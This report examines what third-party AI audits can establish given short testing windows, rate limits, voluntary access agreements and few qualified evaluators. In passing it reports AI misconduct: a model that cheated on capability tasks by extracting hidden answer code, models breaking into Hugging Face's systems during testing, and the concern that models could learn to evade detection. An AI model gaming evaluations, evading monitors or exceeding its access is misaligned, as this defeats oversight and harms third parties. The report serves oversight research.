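# What AI Audits Can Establish With Few Qualified Evaluators and Short Deadlines

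## What an AI audit is and what it is asked to show

An AI audit is an independent check of a company's claims about an AI system, or about its own safety practices, against a standard. The standard may be a law, the company's published policy or accepted good practice in the industry. The auditor comes from outside the company and, where the claim calls for it, sees nonpublic information. Governments, insurers and business customers want audits because they bear part of the risk when a system fails, while the company that built it holds most of the evidence and has commercial reasons to release it on time.

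The practice is young. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, drew lessons from financial auditing, aviation and food safety to propose how it might work for "frontier" systems, meaning those no more than a year behind the best available. They wrote that auditing in their sense, which requires deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. What did exist was a small field of third-party evaluators, people or bodies outside the developer who test a model or review the developer's evidence. Five of them come up again and again:

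- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. METR lives on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models.
- Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, which Apollo Research's *About Apollo* defines as AI systems "covertly pursuing misaligned objectives". It tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024.
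- SecureBio tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, for example to make a dangerous virus.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models after two years of work, by UK AISI's own count.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and NIST has announced agreements for it to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It seems to have a new name, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives a body of that name almost the same role.

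### Evaluation, red-teaming, review and audit

Press reports and company announcements often use "audit" for any outside look at a model. At least four different activities go under the name.

An evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, of what a model can do or tends to do. In April 2026 SecureBio ran its Virology Capabilities Test on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. The model scored 52 per cent, higher than every human expert who had taken the test, although the experts often answered only some of the questions. The tasks stay the same from model to model, so the evaluator can compare the models' scores.

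In a red-team exercise, people act as adversaries and look for failures that a fixed list of questions would miss. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes experts either working through the known steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or starting from a broad goal and seeing how far the model can help them get. This tests a model in more depth than automated testing but with less breadth, and the experts usually try each scenario only once. A red team can also attack the systems around a model. METR's *Updates* page records that a staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

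A review of the developer's own evidence may involve no new testing. The developer argues in writing that a risk is low, and the reviewer looks for gaps in the argument. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model works against the people relying on it, Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. METR followed up on the arguments and obtained further non-public evidence, in writing and in conversation, and Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several revisions. METR (2026) later reviewed an Anthropic report on AI that automates research and published two versions of that review, the second of which accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. A reviewer can consider matters that no test of a model would reach, but starts from the developer's case and has to notice what is missing from it.

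An audit can draw on all of this, along with interviews and internal records. It differs in that it checks against a stated claim or standard and ends with a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. The boundary is less clear in practice. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review among the first audits, at the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels, while METR calls it a review. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sorts the organisation's work into risk assessments, reviews of developers' assessments and model evaluations, with no category for audits.

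In early 2023, METR, then a project of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some people took this to mean that an independent auditor had checked both models. In 2024 METR corrected them, saying that it had not "audited" either one and that the work had been an informal pilot or a research collaboration. The work lacked several things a reader would expect of an audit. Confidentiality agreements covered all of it, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect the decision to release. METR also could not train GPT-4 further, and it never had the version that OpenAI launched, which had improvements relevant to the abilities being tested.

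Access had improved a good deal by June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had the final version of the model and could read its raw reasoning, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff still had to approve the published summary. METR understood this review to cover only confidential material and changed none of its conclusions because of it. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

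### What the evaluator has to work with

A model changes up to its release and often afterwards. Evaluators test whichever checkpoints, or saved versions, the developer gives them. SecureBio had two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 and ran its question sets on the more recent one. Whether the results apply to the product depends on what the developer changed after that checkpoint, and the evaluator may have no way to know. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that even testing the final checkpoint could not have caught certain recent incidents, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

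Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. An evaluator may rewrite the prompts, give the model software tools, let it make repeated attempts or train it further on similar tasks. In March 2026 UK AISI, working with the security company Irregular, reported that models succeeded more often at hacking tasks when testers allowed a larger budget for each evaluation. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the tester stopped early. AISI wrote in its early account that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much ability as a well-motivated user might.

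Safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, complicate elicitation. They include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline, and filters outside the model that block requests. A model that declines to answer reveals little about what it knows. On one set of SecureBio's protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 refused so often that the remaining answers supported few conclusions. SecureBio therefore asks developers for versions without filters or safety training, and for a version close to the one customers will get. OpenAI switched off its biological filters for the GPT-5.5 tests, which made the model's ability easier to see but meant that SecureBio could not say how reliably the released product would refuse.

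Audits also differ in how much access the evaluator has to the model. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, as a customer does. With white-box access, the evaluator can also examine the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and the activations (the values it computes while producing an answer). If a model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, a black-box evaluator can rephrase the question, while a white-box evaluator can also alter the weights to test whether the model already had the knowledge. Some arrangements fall in between, as when METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning without examining its weights. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only black-box access.

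The public mostly learns about this work from system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, describes the pre-release tests and reports Anthropic's judgement that the model shows "no new concerning alignment properties". A system card is the developer's own account, even where outside evaluators contributed to it, so an auditor would treat it as a set of claims to check. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often omit details of method and sometimes don't name the outside evaluators.

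### Five kinds of claim

The claims that developers make, and that regulators and buyers want checked, fall into five kinds.

1. The model can do something dangerous. It might be able to break into a computer network, or guide a novice through work with a virus. SecureBio's GPT-5.5 results support a limited claim of this kind, about expert knowledge of virology.
2. The model cannot do something dangerous. A developer may use this to justify a release without extra protections. METR's judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research belongs here.
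3. The safeguards hold. Here the model may well have the dangerous ability, and the question is whether a determined person can get at it. SecureBio left this open for GPT-5.5, since it had not systematically tried to break the protections.
4. The model will behave well in use. This concerns what a model tends to do when nobody is trying to misuse it, such as whether it deceives its users or exceeds its permissions. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.
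5. The company follows its stated practices. It may have promised to monitor its AI agents, protect the weights from theft or finish certain tests before launch. The evidence is in records, systems and staff interviews, and testing the model will supply little of it.

Evidence for one kind of claim often doesn't support another. A buyer who reads that an outside laboratory "tested the model for biological risk" needs to know whether the laboratory measured the model's biological knowledge or tried to bypass its filters, because a week of testing may have covered only one of these.

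### Why absence is harder to show than presence

If a model writes a working attack on a piece of software and others can reproduce the result, that one success shows it has the ability. To show that a model lacks the ability, an evaluator would have to rule out every prompt, tool, budget and course of further training that a capable user might try, after testing only some of them.

The same logic applies to claims about safeguards and company practice. One successful bypass disproves a claim that safeguards always hold, but if testers find none in a week, one may still exist. When the UK government announced AISI's report on its first two years of testing, it said that every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. Similarly, one unmonitored system can disprove a company's claim that it monitors everything. To confirm that claim, the auditor needs reason to believe that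 the company disclosed every system it runs. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem.

If an evaluator runs *n* independent trials and sees no failure, the highest failure rate *p* compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*. Three hundred trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 1 per cent, or some 10,000 failures in a million uses. This bound assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Attackers do not choose their prompts at random, so the formula understates how often safeguards could fail.

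Claims that a model has a skill also need care, because a model can score well without having it. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and the higher figure is well beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. METR considered neither figure robust. It instead based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

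A lack of bad signs can be a reason for concern. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer such signs, because they might have learned to evade detection. It added that settling the question would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, not just ordinary testing before release. AISI had concluded more broadly in its early account that the science was too immature for outside tests to certify any system as "safe".

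### Two deadlines

More time would narrow some of these gaps, but two dates limit how much of it there is.

One deadline is the model's release. The developer sets the date, and the evaluator cannot begin until there is a checkpoint worth testing. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Alongside the automated tests, three of its biologists spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model. Findings that arrive after the launch may still lead to fixes, but they cannot affect the decision to release.

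The other is the date a buyer signs a contract. A hospital or government department choosing an AI product can usually examine only the product and the documents the seller provides, so it depends on tests that others ran earlier, perhaps on a different version. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A procurement can easily take longer than that, and the contract may run for years.

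## Arranging access before release: who tests, on what terms and for how long

An outside evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to provide it. Some US states have begun to legislate for audits, but developers' arrangements with evaluators in 2026 were voluntary, including those with the US and UK governments. Developers therefore have a large say in who tests, what the testers can use and when they must stop.

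### What developer and evaluator have to settle

The company and the evaluator first have to agree which checkpoint the evaluator will test and for how long. They also have to agree whether the safeguards stay on, how many requests the evaluator may send, and whether the evaluator may read the model's reasoning or the company's internal documents. Each term affects what the evaluator can conclude.

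METR's tests of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 illustrate the usual sequence. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the Substack writer miclchen collected the dates from public documents. METR received the first checkpoint on 10 July and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR had reported a serious problem in those results, OpenAI would have had six days to fix it or postpone the launch.

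The testing window is shorter than the gap between first access and launch, and evaluators spend part of it connecting their tools to the model, checking that their tests run properly and writing up the results. The developer can also send a new checkpoint partway through. Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ahead of a launch on 5 February, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

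Evaluators can gain time by starting earlier, but then they test a less finished model. Starting in early March 2024, more than two months before launch, OpenAI gave outside red-teamers access to snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training and safety work. In its week with GPT-4.5, METR likewise tested an earlier checkpoint.

"External" testers are not always independent. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes how a Microsoft red team with more than 70 experts tested several checkpoints over several weeks. miclchen notes that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor. An auditor could use the team's findings as evidence but could not count them as an independent check.

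The agreement also settles who may publish. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's summary of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, as the previous section explained. Other evaluators may work under stricter terms that the public never sees. Anyone who relies on a favourable result should ask whether the developer could have blocked an unfavourable one.

If a developer declines to take part, the evaluator can usually only test the model after release, with the same access as a customer. By then the developer has already decided to launch, and the evaluator cannot test a version without filters.

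### The US government's voluntary framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up voluntary testing by the federal government. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

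The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", who get early access partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

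The 30 days are a maximum, and the government could agree to far fewer. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Since the benchmark concerns cyber capabilities, the order does not provide for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it deceives its users. It also gives third-party evaluators such as METR no access of their own. Section 3 rules out mandatory licensing, so a developer can stay out of the framework without breaching the order.

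The agencies met their deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported on 4 August that the framework was complete and that talks on the next steps had begun. The White House briefed invited companies on the framework without publishing it. The text was still unreleased on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might stay out of the framework because they knew too little about it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

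The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects instead that the NSA helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the position to catch a mistake. The order weakens this objection a little by spreading the design of the benchmark over several agencies, but the NSA director makes the final determination and the threshold is secret. The article recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from the developers. The article acknowledges that adding an assessor would take more time, which could be a problem in a window of 30 days or less.

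It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. In late June, before the framework existed, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that the administration also blocked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that month over national security concerns, and restored access only after weeks of negotiation. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. That may be true of the framework as written, but a company whose model was recently blocked will probably hesitate to decline an invitation.

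### The US testing centre

CAISI, which tested Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 before release, now operates as CAISSI. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News) that the Commerce Department had hired and fired a director within days in April, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of the parent institute has run the centre as acting director. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

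Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money.

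The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. If a system card mentions a CAISI test and the centre publishes nothing about it, outsiders have only the developer's account of the result.

### The UK institute and the request of September 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models with developers' consent, and in September 2026 it lost some of that consent because of a US government decision. On 24 September, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarised both accounts and named the Office of the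 National Cyber Director as the source of the request. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Anthropic appears to have gone along with it. The company had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, and its announcement said that only certain US organisations could use the model, though the company was working with the government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

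The request seems to have lasted less than three weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it and that American developers could again give AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters' version of the story in the Straits Times, reports that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment. The latest reported position, that AISI may test American models before release, therefore rests on one newspaper's account.

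The withdrawal was unrelated to the quality of AISI's work. A regulator or buyer who plans to rely on AISI's results for a future model should allow for the possibility that there won't be any.

### How long evaluators have had

Developers and evaluators sometimes publish the length of a testing window, and miclchen has gathered the published figures up to April 2026. The list needs some caution because Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, with spot checks and corrections by miclchen, and its introduction refers readers who need verified information to the original documents. The last column of the table gives the source document for each figure so that readers can check it. The weekday counts are conversions that ignore public holidays.

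| Model and release date | Evaluator | Reported window | Weekdays | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 | METR's report |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | System card |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | "15 days" or "three weeks" | 11 to 15 | System card; METR's report |
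| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | 5 at most | Paper by Stein and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | 6 | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | One week, with at least 2 to 3 days of red-teaming | 5 | System card |
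| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | One week | 5 | System card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | System card |

The two figures for o3 and o4-mini would agree if OpenAI was counting working days, since three weeks contain 15 of them. The discrepancy is small, but it shows why an audit report should give start and end dates. "Eight days" could mean eight working days or eight calendar days that include a weekend.

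The list stops in April 2026, so it does not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 or anything later. For those models, readers have to rely on the system cards and the evaluators' own reports.

### The 20-day guidance

Two documents from 2025 suggest how long an evaluation ought to take, and both arrive at 20 business days, or four working weeks.

One is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.4, as miclchen quotes it, describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Systemic risks are, roughly, the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. The word "most" allows exceptions, but a developer that gave evaluators only five days would presumably have to explain why its case was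 different.

The other is AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations. It is worded more narrowly, stating that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" to get through the stages of an evaluation when the system is "substantially novel". A developer could reasonably argue in some cases that a modest update to a model evaluators already know needs less time. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, which AISI had tested. But the developer's word is not enough to establish that an update is modest, because that is one of the things an evaluation is supposed to find out.

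No window in the table reaches the recommended 20 weekdays. The closest are METR's three weeks with GPT-5 and its work on o3 and o4-mini. METR received GPT-5 exactly 20 weekdays before the release, but it is unclear whether METR could still use the model after sharing its preliminary results. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the recommended period.

The US framework allows the government at most 30 days, or 20 to 22 weekdays, which is about the minimum that the European code treats as normal.

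### Whether the windows are shrinking

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

Parts of the published record fit this. In early 2024 Google gave outside groups black-box access to Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks", and the GPT-4o red-teamers had more than two months before launch. Two years later AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6. But these cases involve different companies, evaluators and kinds of work. Open-ended red-teaming can start on early snapshots months before launch, while a fixed set of tests on a nearly final model has to wait until close to launch.

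A fairer comparison follows one evaluator with one developer over time. METR had about a week with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, a week with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and then about three weeks with o3 and o4-mini, three with GPT-5 and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. CAISI had a week with each of the two Opus models. There is no steady trend for any of the three evaluators, and AISI and CAISI have too few data points to establish one.

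Gaps in the record make it harder still. For many models that went through outside testing, nobody published how long the testing lasted, and miclchen warns that the known cases may not represent the industry. The true average is shorter than the table suggests if developers tend to disclose the windows they are proud of, but longer if evaluators tend to mention a window's length only when it was too short. The list also ends three months before the testers complained to Axios, so it can't be used to check what they said about the summer of 2026.

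The record does support the more limited claim that published windows have mostly been one or two weeks, well short of the recommended four. The testers could also be right that they are falling behind, even if the number of days hasn't changed. As models take on longer tasks, each test takes more computing power and more time, so an evaluator completes fewer tests in a week than before.

### Rate limits

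How much testing an evaluator can do depends on the terms of access as well as the number of days. Testers told Axios that developers often give them a single API endpoint, the connection through which their software sends requests to the model, to share with other testers. The endpoint also has a rate limit, which caps how much they can send in a given time. They reach it quickly, so they cannot run large or thorough evaluations before the launch.

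Daily limits, shared access and short testing windows all reduce what each tester can rule out. Suppose an endpoint allows *r* attempts a day, *k* testers share it equally, and the window lasts *d* days. Each tester can make *n* = *rd*/*k* attempts. If a tester finds no failures, the highest failure rate compatible with that result is about 3/*n*, or 3*k*/(*rd*), by the rule from the previous section. With 600 attempts a day, three testers and five days, each tester makes 1,000 attempts and can rule out failure rates above about 0.3 per cent. Over 20 days the figure falls to about 0.075 per cent.

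Sharing an endpoint restricts testing as much as shortening the access window does. A tester with sole use of the endpoint could do in seven days what would take 20 days if two others were also using it. The developer could at least partly make up for a short window by raising the rate limit or giving each evaluator a separate endpoint.

An endpoint that is ten times faster would not make people ten times faster at reading transcripts, noticing odd behaviour or designing follow-up tests. The arithmetic also holds only if each attempt takes few requests and is independent of the others. When a model works as an agent, one attempt may involve hundreds of requests over several hours, so a limit that is generous for multiple-choice questions may allow only a handful of long tasks.

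An evaluator's report should give the number of attempts as well as the dates, because two evaluators with a week each may have gathered very different amounts of evidence.

### Goodwill and the cost of access

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all seem to arise because companies give access to their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator that publicly criticizes its terms or publishes something embarrassing may worry about being excluded next time. That worry could affect what evaluators test and how they word their findings, and readers of the final report would have no way to tell.

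The government institutes have not had much more time despite their official status. AISI and CAISI had about a week or less with each of the Claude models in the table, while METR, a nonprofit, had three weeks with GPT-5. Neither institute could compel a developer to wait, which is consistent with Chan's explanation. The short testing periods would also be consistent with a simpler explanation, that the final version of a model tends to be ready only shortly before the company wants to sell it.

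The Axios article includes no developer's response to the complaints about access. Elsewhere, some developers have acknowledged the time pressure. Anthropic described the arrangement for testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". System cards also show that developers give testers more access than ordinary customers get, such as models without filters and several checkpoints.

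Longer access would have real drawbacks for developers. Each week of waiting delays sales, and a rival may launch first. Computing power used to serve testers is not available for research or paying customers. Each outside organisation with access also adds to the risk that details of an unreleased model will leak, and the American order accordingly makes government access subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Without figures from the developers, nobody outside can judge whether these drawbacks justify five days of access rather than 20.

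Testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without a person directing them. Longer testing gives such models more opportunities to cause harm unless the developer contains them better. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued that public launch is too late to bring in outsiders, because a smart, misaligned model would already do damage during training or internal tests. Testing during training would also free evaluators from the launch deadline, though they would need much closer access to the company, perhaps as embedded staff.

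### The auditors due by 31 December

The companies have since promised to bring in more outsiders. On 29 September 2026, six of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord set no deadlines, but the White House published several in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that each company had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each must form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

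The pledge sets a deadline for hiring an auditor but not for finishing the audit, and it remains voluntary. A company could meet it by signing a contract on 31 December that gives the auditor a week with one checkpoint and no right to publish. A contract that gives the auditor four weeks, a private endpoint and freedom to report its findings would also meet it. Outsiders will know which terms a company agreed to only if the company or its auditor publishes them.

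## Finding the people and the money: how many evaluators there are and how many the new laws need

Six companies have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but few people are qualified to do the work, and state laws will increase demand for them. In November, Irwin (2026) reported in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people had the right skills to staff a strict auditing regime. Kevin Frazier, who teaches some of those skills at the University of Texas School of Law, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Most proposals would give the auditing to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies approved under a law to assess AI systems or developers.

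### How many people there are

METR's staffing problem is the best documented. Business Insider visited its Berkeley office in July 2026. A Chinese summary of the resulting article, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), gives METR's staff as 35 and its top advertised salary as $503,000. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said she would like to make the team many times larger and could raise the money, but could not find the people.

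METR's finances support her point about money. By August 2026 METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Some of that may be for later years, but a shortage of funds would not explain the vacancies. Low pay does not seem to explain them either, since METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of the top AI companies. But it does not offer shares, which for some candidates could be worth more than the salary.

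Barnes's account of METR's recruitment is limited evidence about the whole field, because METR may set an unusually high bar and has a reason to say it needs applicants. Still, the account fits what Irwin heard from people outside METR. The UK government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance also listed a lack of skills among the obstacles to growth, though it covered a much wider market that includes checks on ordinary AI products.

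The US testing centre's budget of $10 million a year would pay about 20 people at METR's top salary, with nothing left for computing or offices. Civil service pay is lower, so the centre can employ more than 20, but it may lose candidates to employers who pay more.

Several developers now depend on the same few groups. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had brought six METR employees into its offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). These "embedded evaluators" are outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its own staff. A month later OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. They include METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

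The six people at Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's staff as of August. METR also has its own research to do. Its November report on what public models can do, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), had 11 contributors, though some may have worked on it only briefly. An organisation of this size cannot send a team of six to every developer that asks.

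### Which skills are scarce

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team must include every role on the development team, because auditors cannot audit a role that none of them shares. For example, if a developer has specialists in preparing training data and the audit team has none, the auditors may not know what to ask or whether an answer is plausible.

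On this view, the number of auditors is a poor guide to whether they can do an audit, because ten experts in cybersecurity cannot replace one missing expert in training data.

Chiodo's rule is probably too strict for a narrow audit. An auditor checking whether a company ran certain tests before launch does not need a specialist in chip design. The rule is more persuasive for a broad conclusion, such as that a developer manages its risks well, because a serious problem could lie in any part of the company. One specialist can also serve several teams, provided that the audits do not all fall in the same month. Spending ten days on each of six audits takes only 60 working days of the year.

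The scarcest skill may be designing evaluations. METR recently asked AI models to invent new evaluations, and its employees found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The result would be more informative if we knew what share of human proposals METR's staff find useful, which could also be low. But it suggests that AI will not soon relieve the shortage of people who can decide what to test, even if it relieves the shortage of those who run the tests and read the output.

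People with research skills are also scarce. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, told Business Insider that a shortage of people limited how many questions the team could study, particularly about models' internal reasoning. He would like the whole field to be ten times larger.

People who can run an existing benchmark seem easier to find. Many firms, including the defence contractor Booz Allen, already evaluate AI systems for clients. But Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, says in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations look only at performance and leave out, for instance, how often a model introduces vulnerabilities into software or how much its answers vary. These firms could expand their routine testing, but their staff might need training before they could judge whether a model is dangerous.

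Evaluators need some specialists only briefly, and these need not come from the AI field. For example, SecureBio's three biologists each spent about a day on open-ended conversations with GPT-5.5. Virologists have other jobs, and an evaluator can hire them by the day if it has someone who can turn their knowledge into a test.

Audits of company practice need people who can read policies, interview staff and trace records. Financial and security auditors already do this, so a larger workforce is available when a law requires checking whether a company kept its promises than when it requires checking whether its models are safe. These auditors would still need colleagues who understand the systems. Frazier complained that very few people can answer both the technical questions and "related internal governance questions".

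### Independence makes the pool smaller

Many people with the right skills learned them at the companies they would now be auditing. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community had always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of the leading companies were well suited to evaluating models. But some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to those companies.

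Curi reported two examples involving METR. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR, and one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that the investigator's spouse joined the board after the investigation ended.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The group published an open letter on how embedded evaluators should operate, which calls for them to be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman objects that many of the organisations share board members, advisers and donors, and that much of their money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded a large part of AI safety research. The head of one member organisation, Guidelight, used to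 be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

These connections make it harder to increase the supply of auditors, though they do not show that any finding was biased. The quickest source of new auditors is the staff of AI companies, so a regulator that barred recent employees would wait longer for each recruit. If it admitted them freely, critics might dismiss the audits.

The rules on money have a similar effect. Like METR, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that designs standards for audits, refuses cash from the leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI took no payment for auditing Google DeepMind. Donors can support a few audits on these terms, but if a law required dozens every year, auditors would need a steadier source of money. Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested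 that the industry pay into a common fund, so that no auditor depends on the company it audits.

Embedded evaluators may also lose their independence. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that working alongside a company's employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo gave the example of Friday staff drinks, after which it becomes hard to criticize people who are almost friends. An evaluation organization could prevent this by rotating its staff between companies, but it would then need more people, and each newcomer would spend weeks learning how the company works.

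### What a thorough investigation costs

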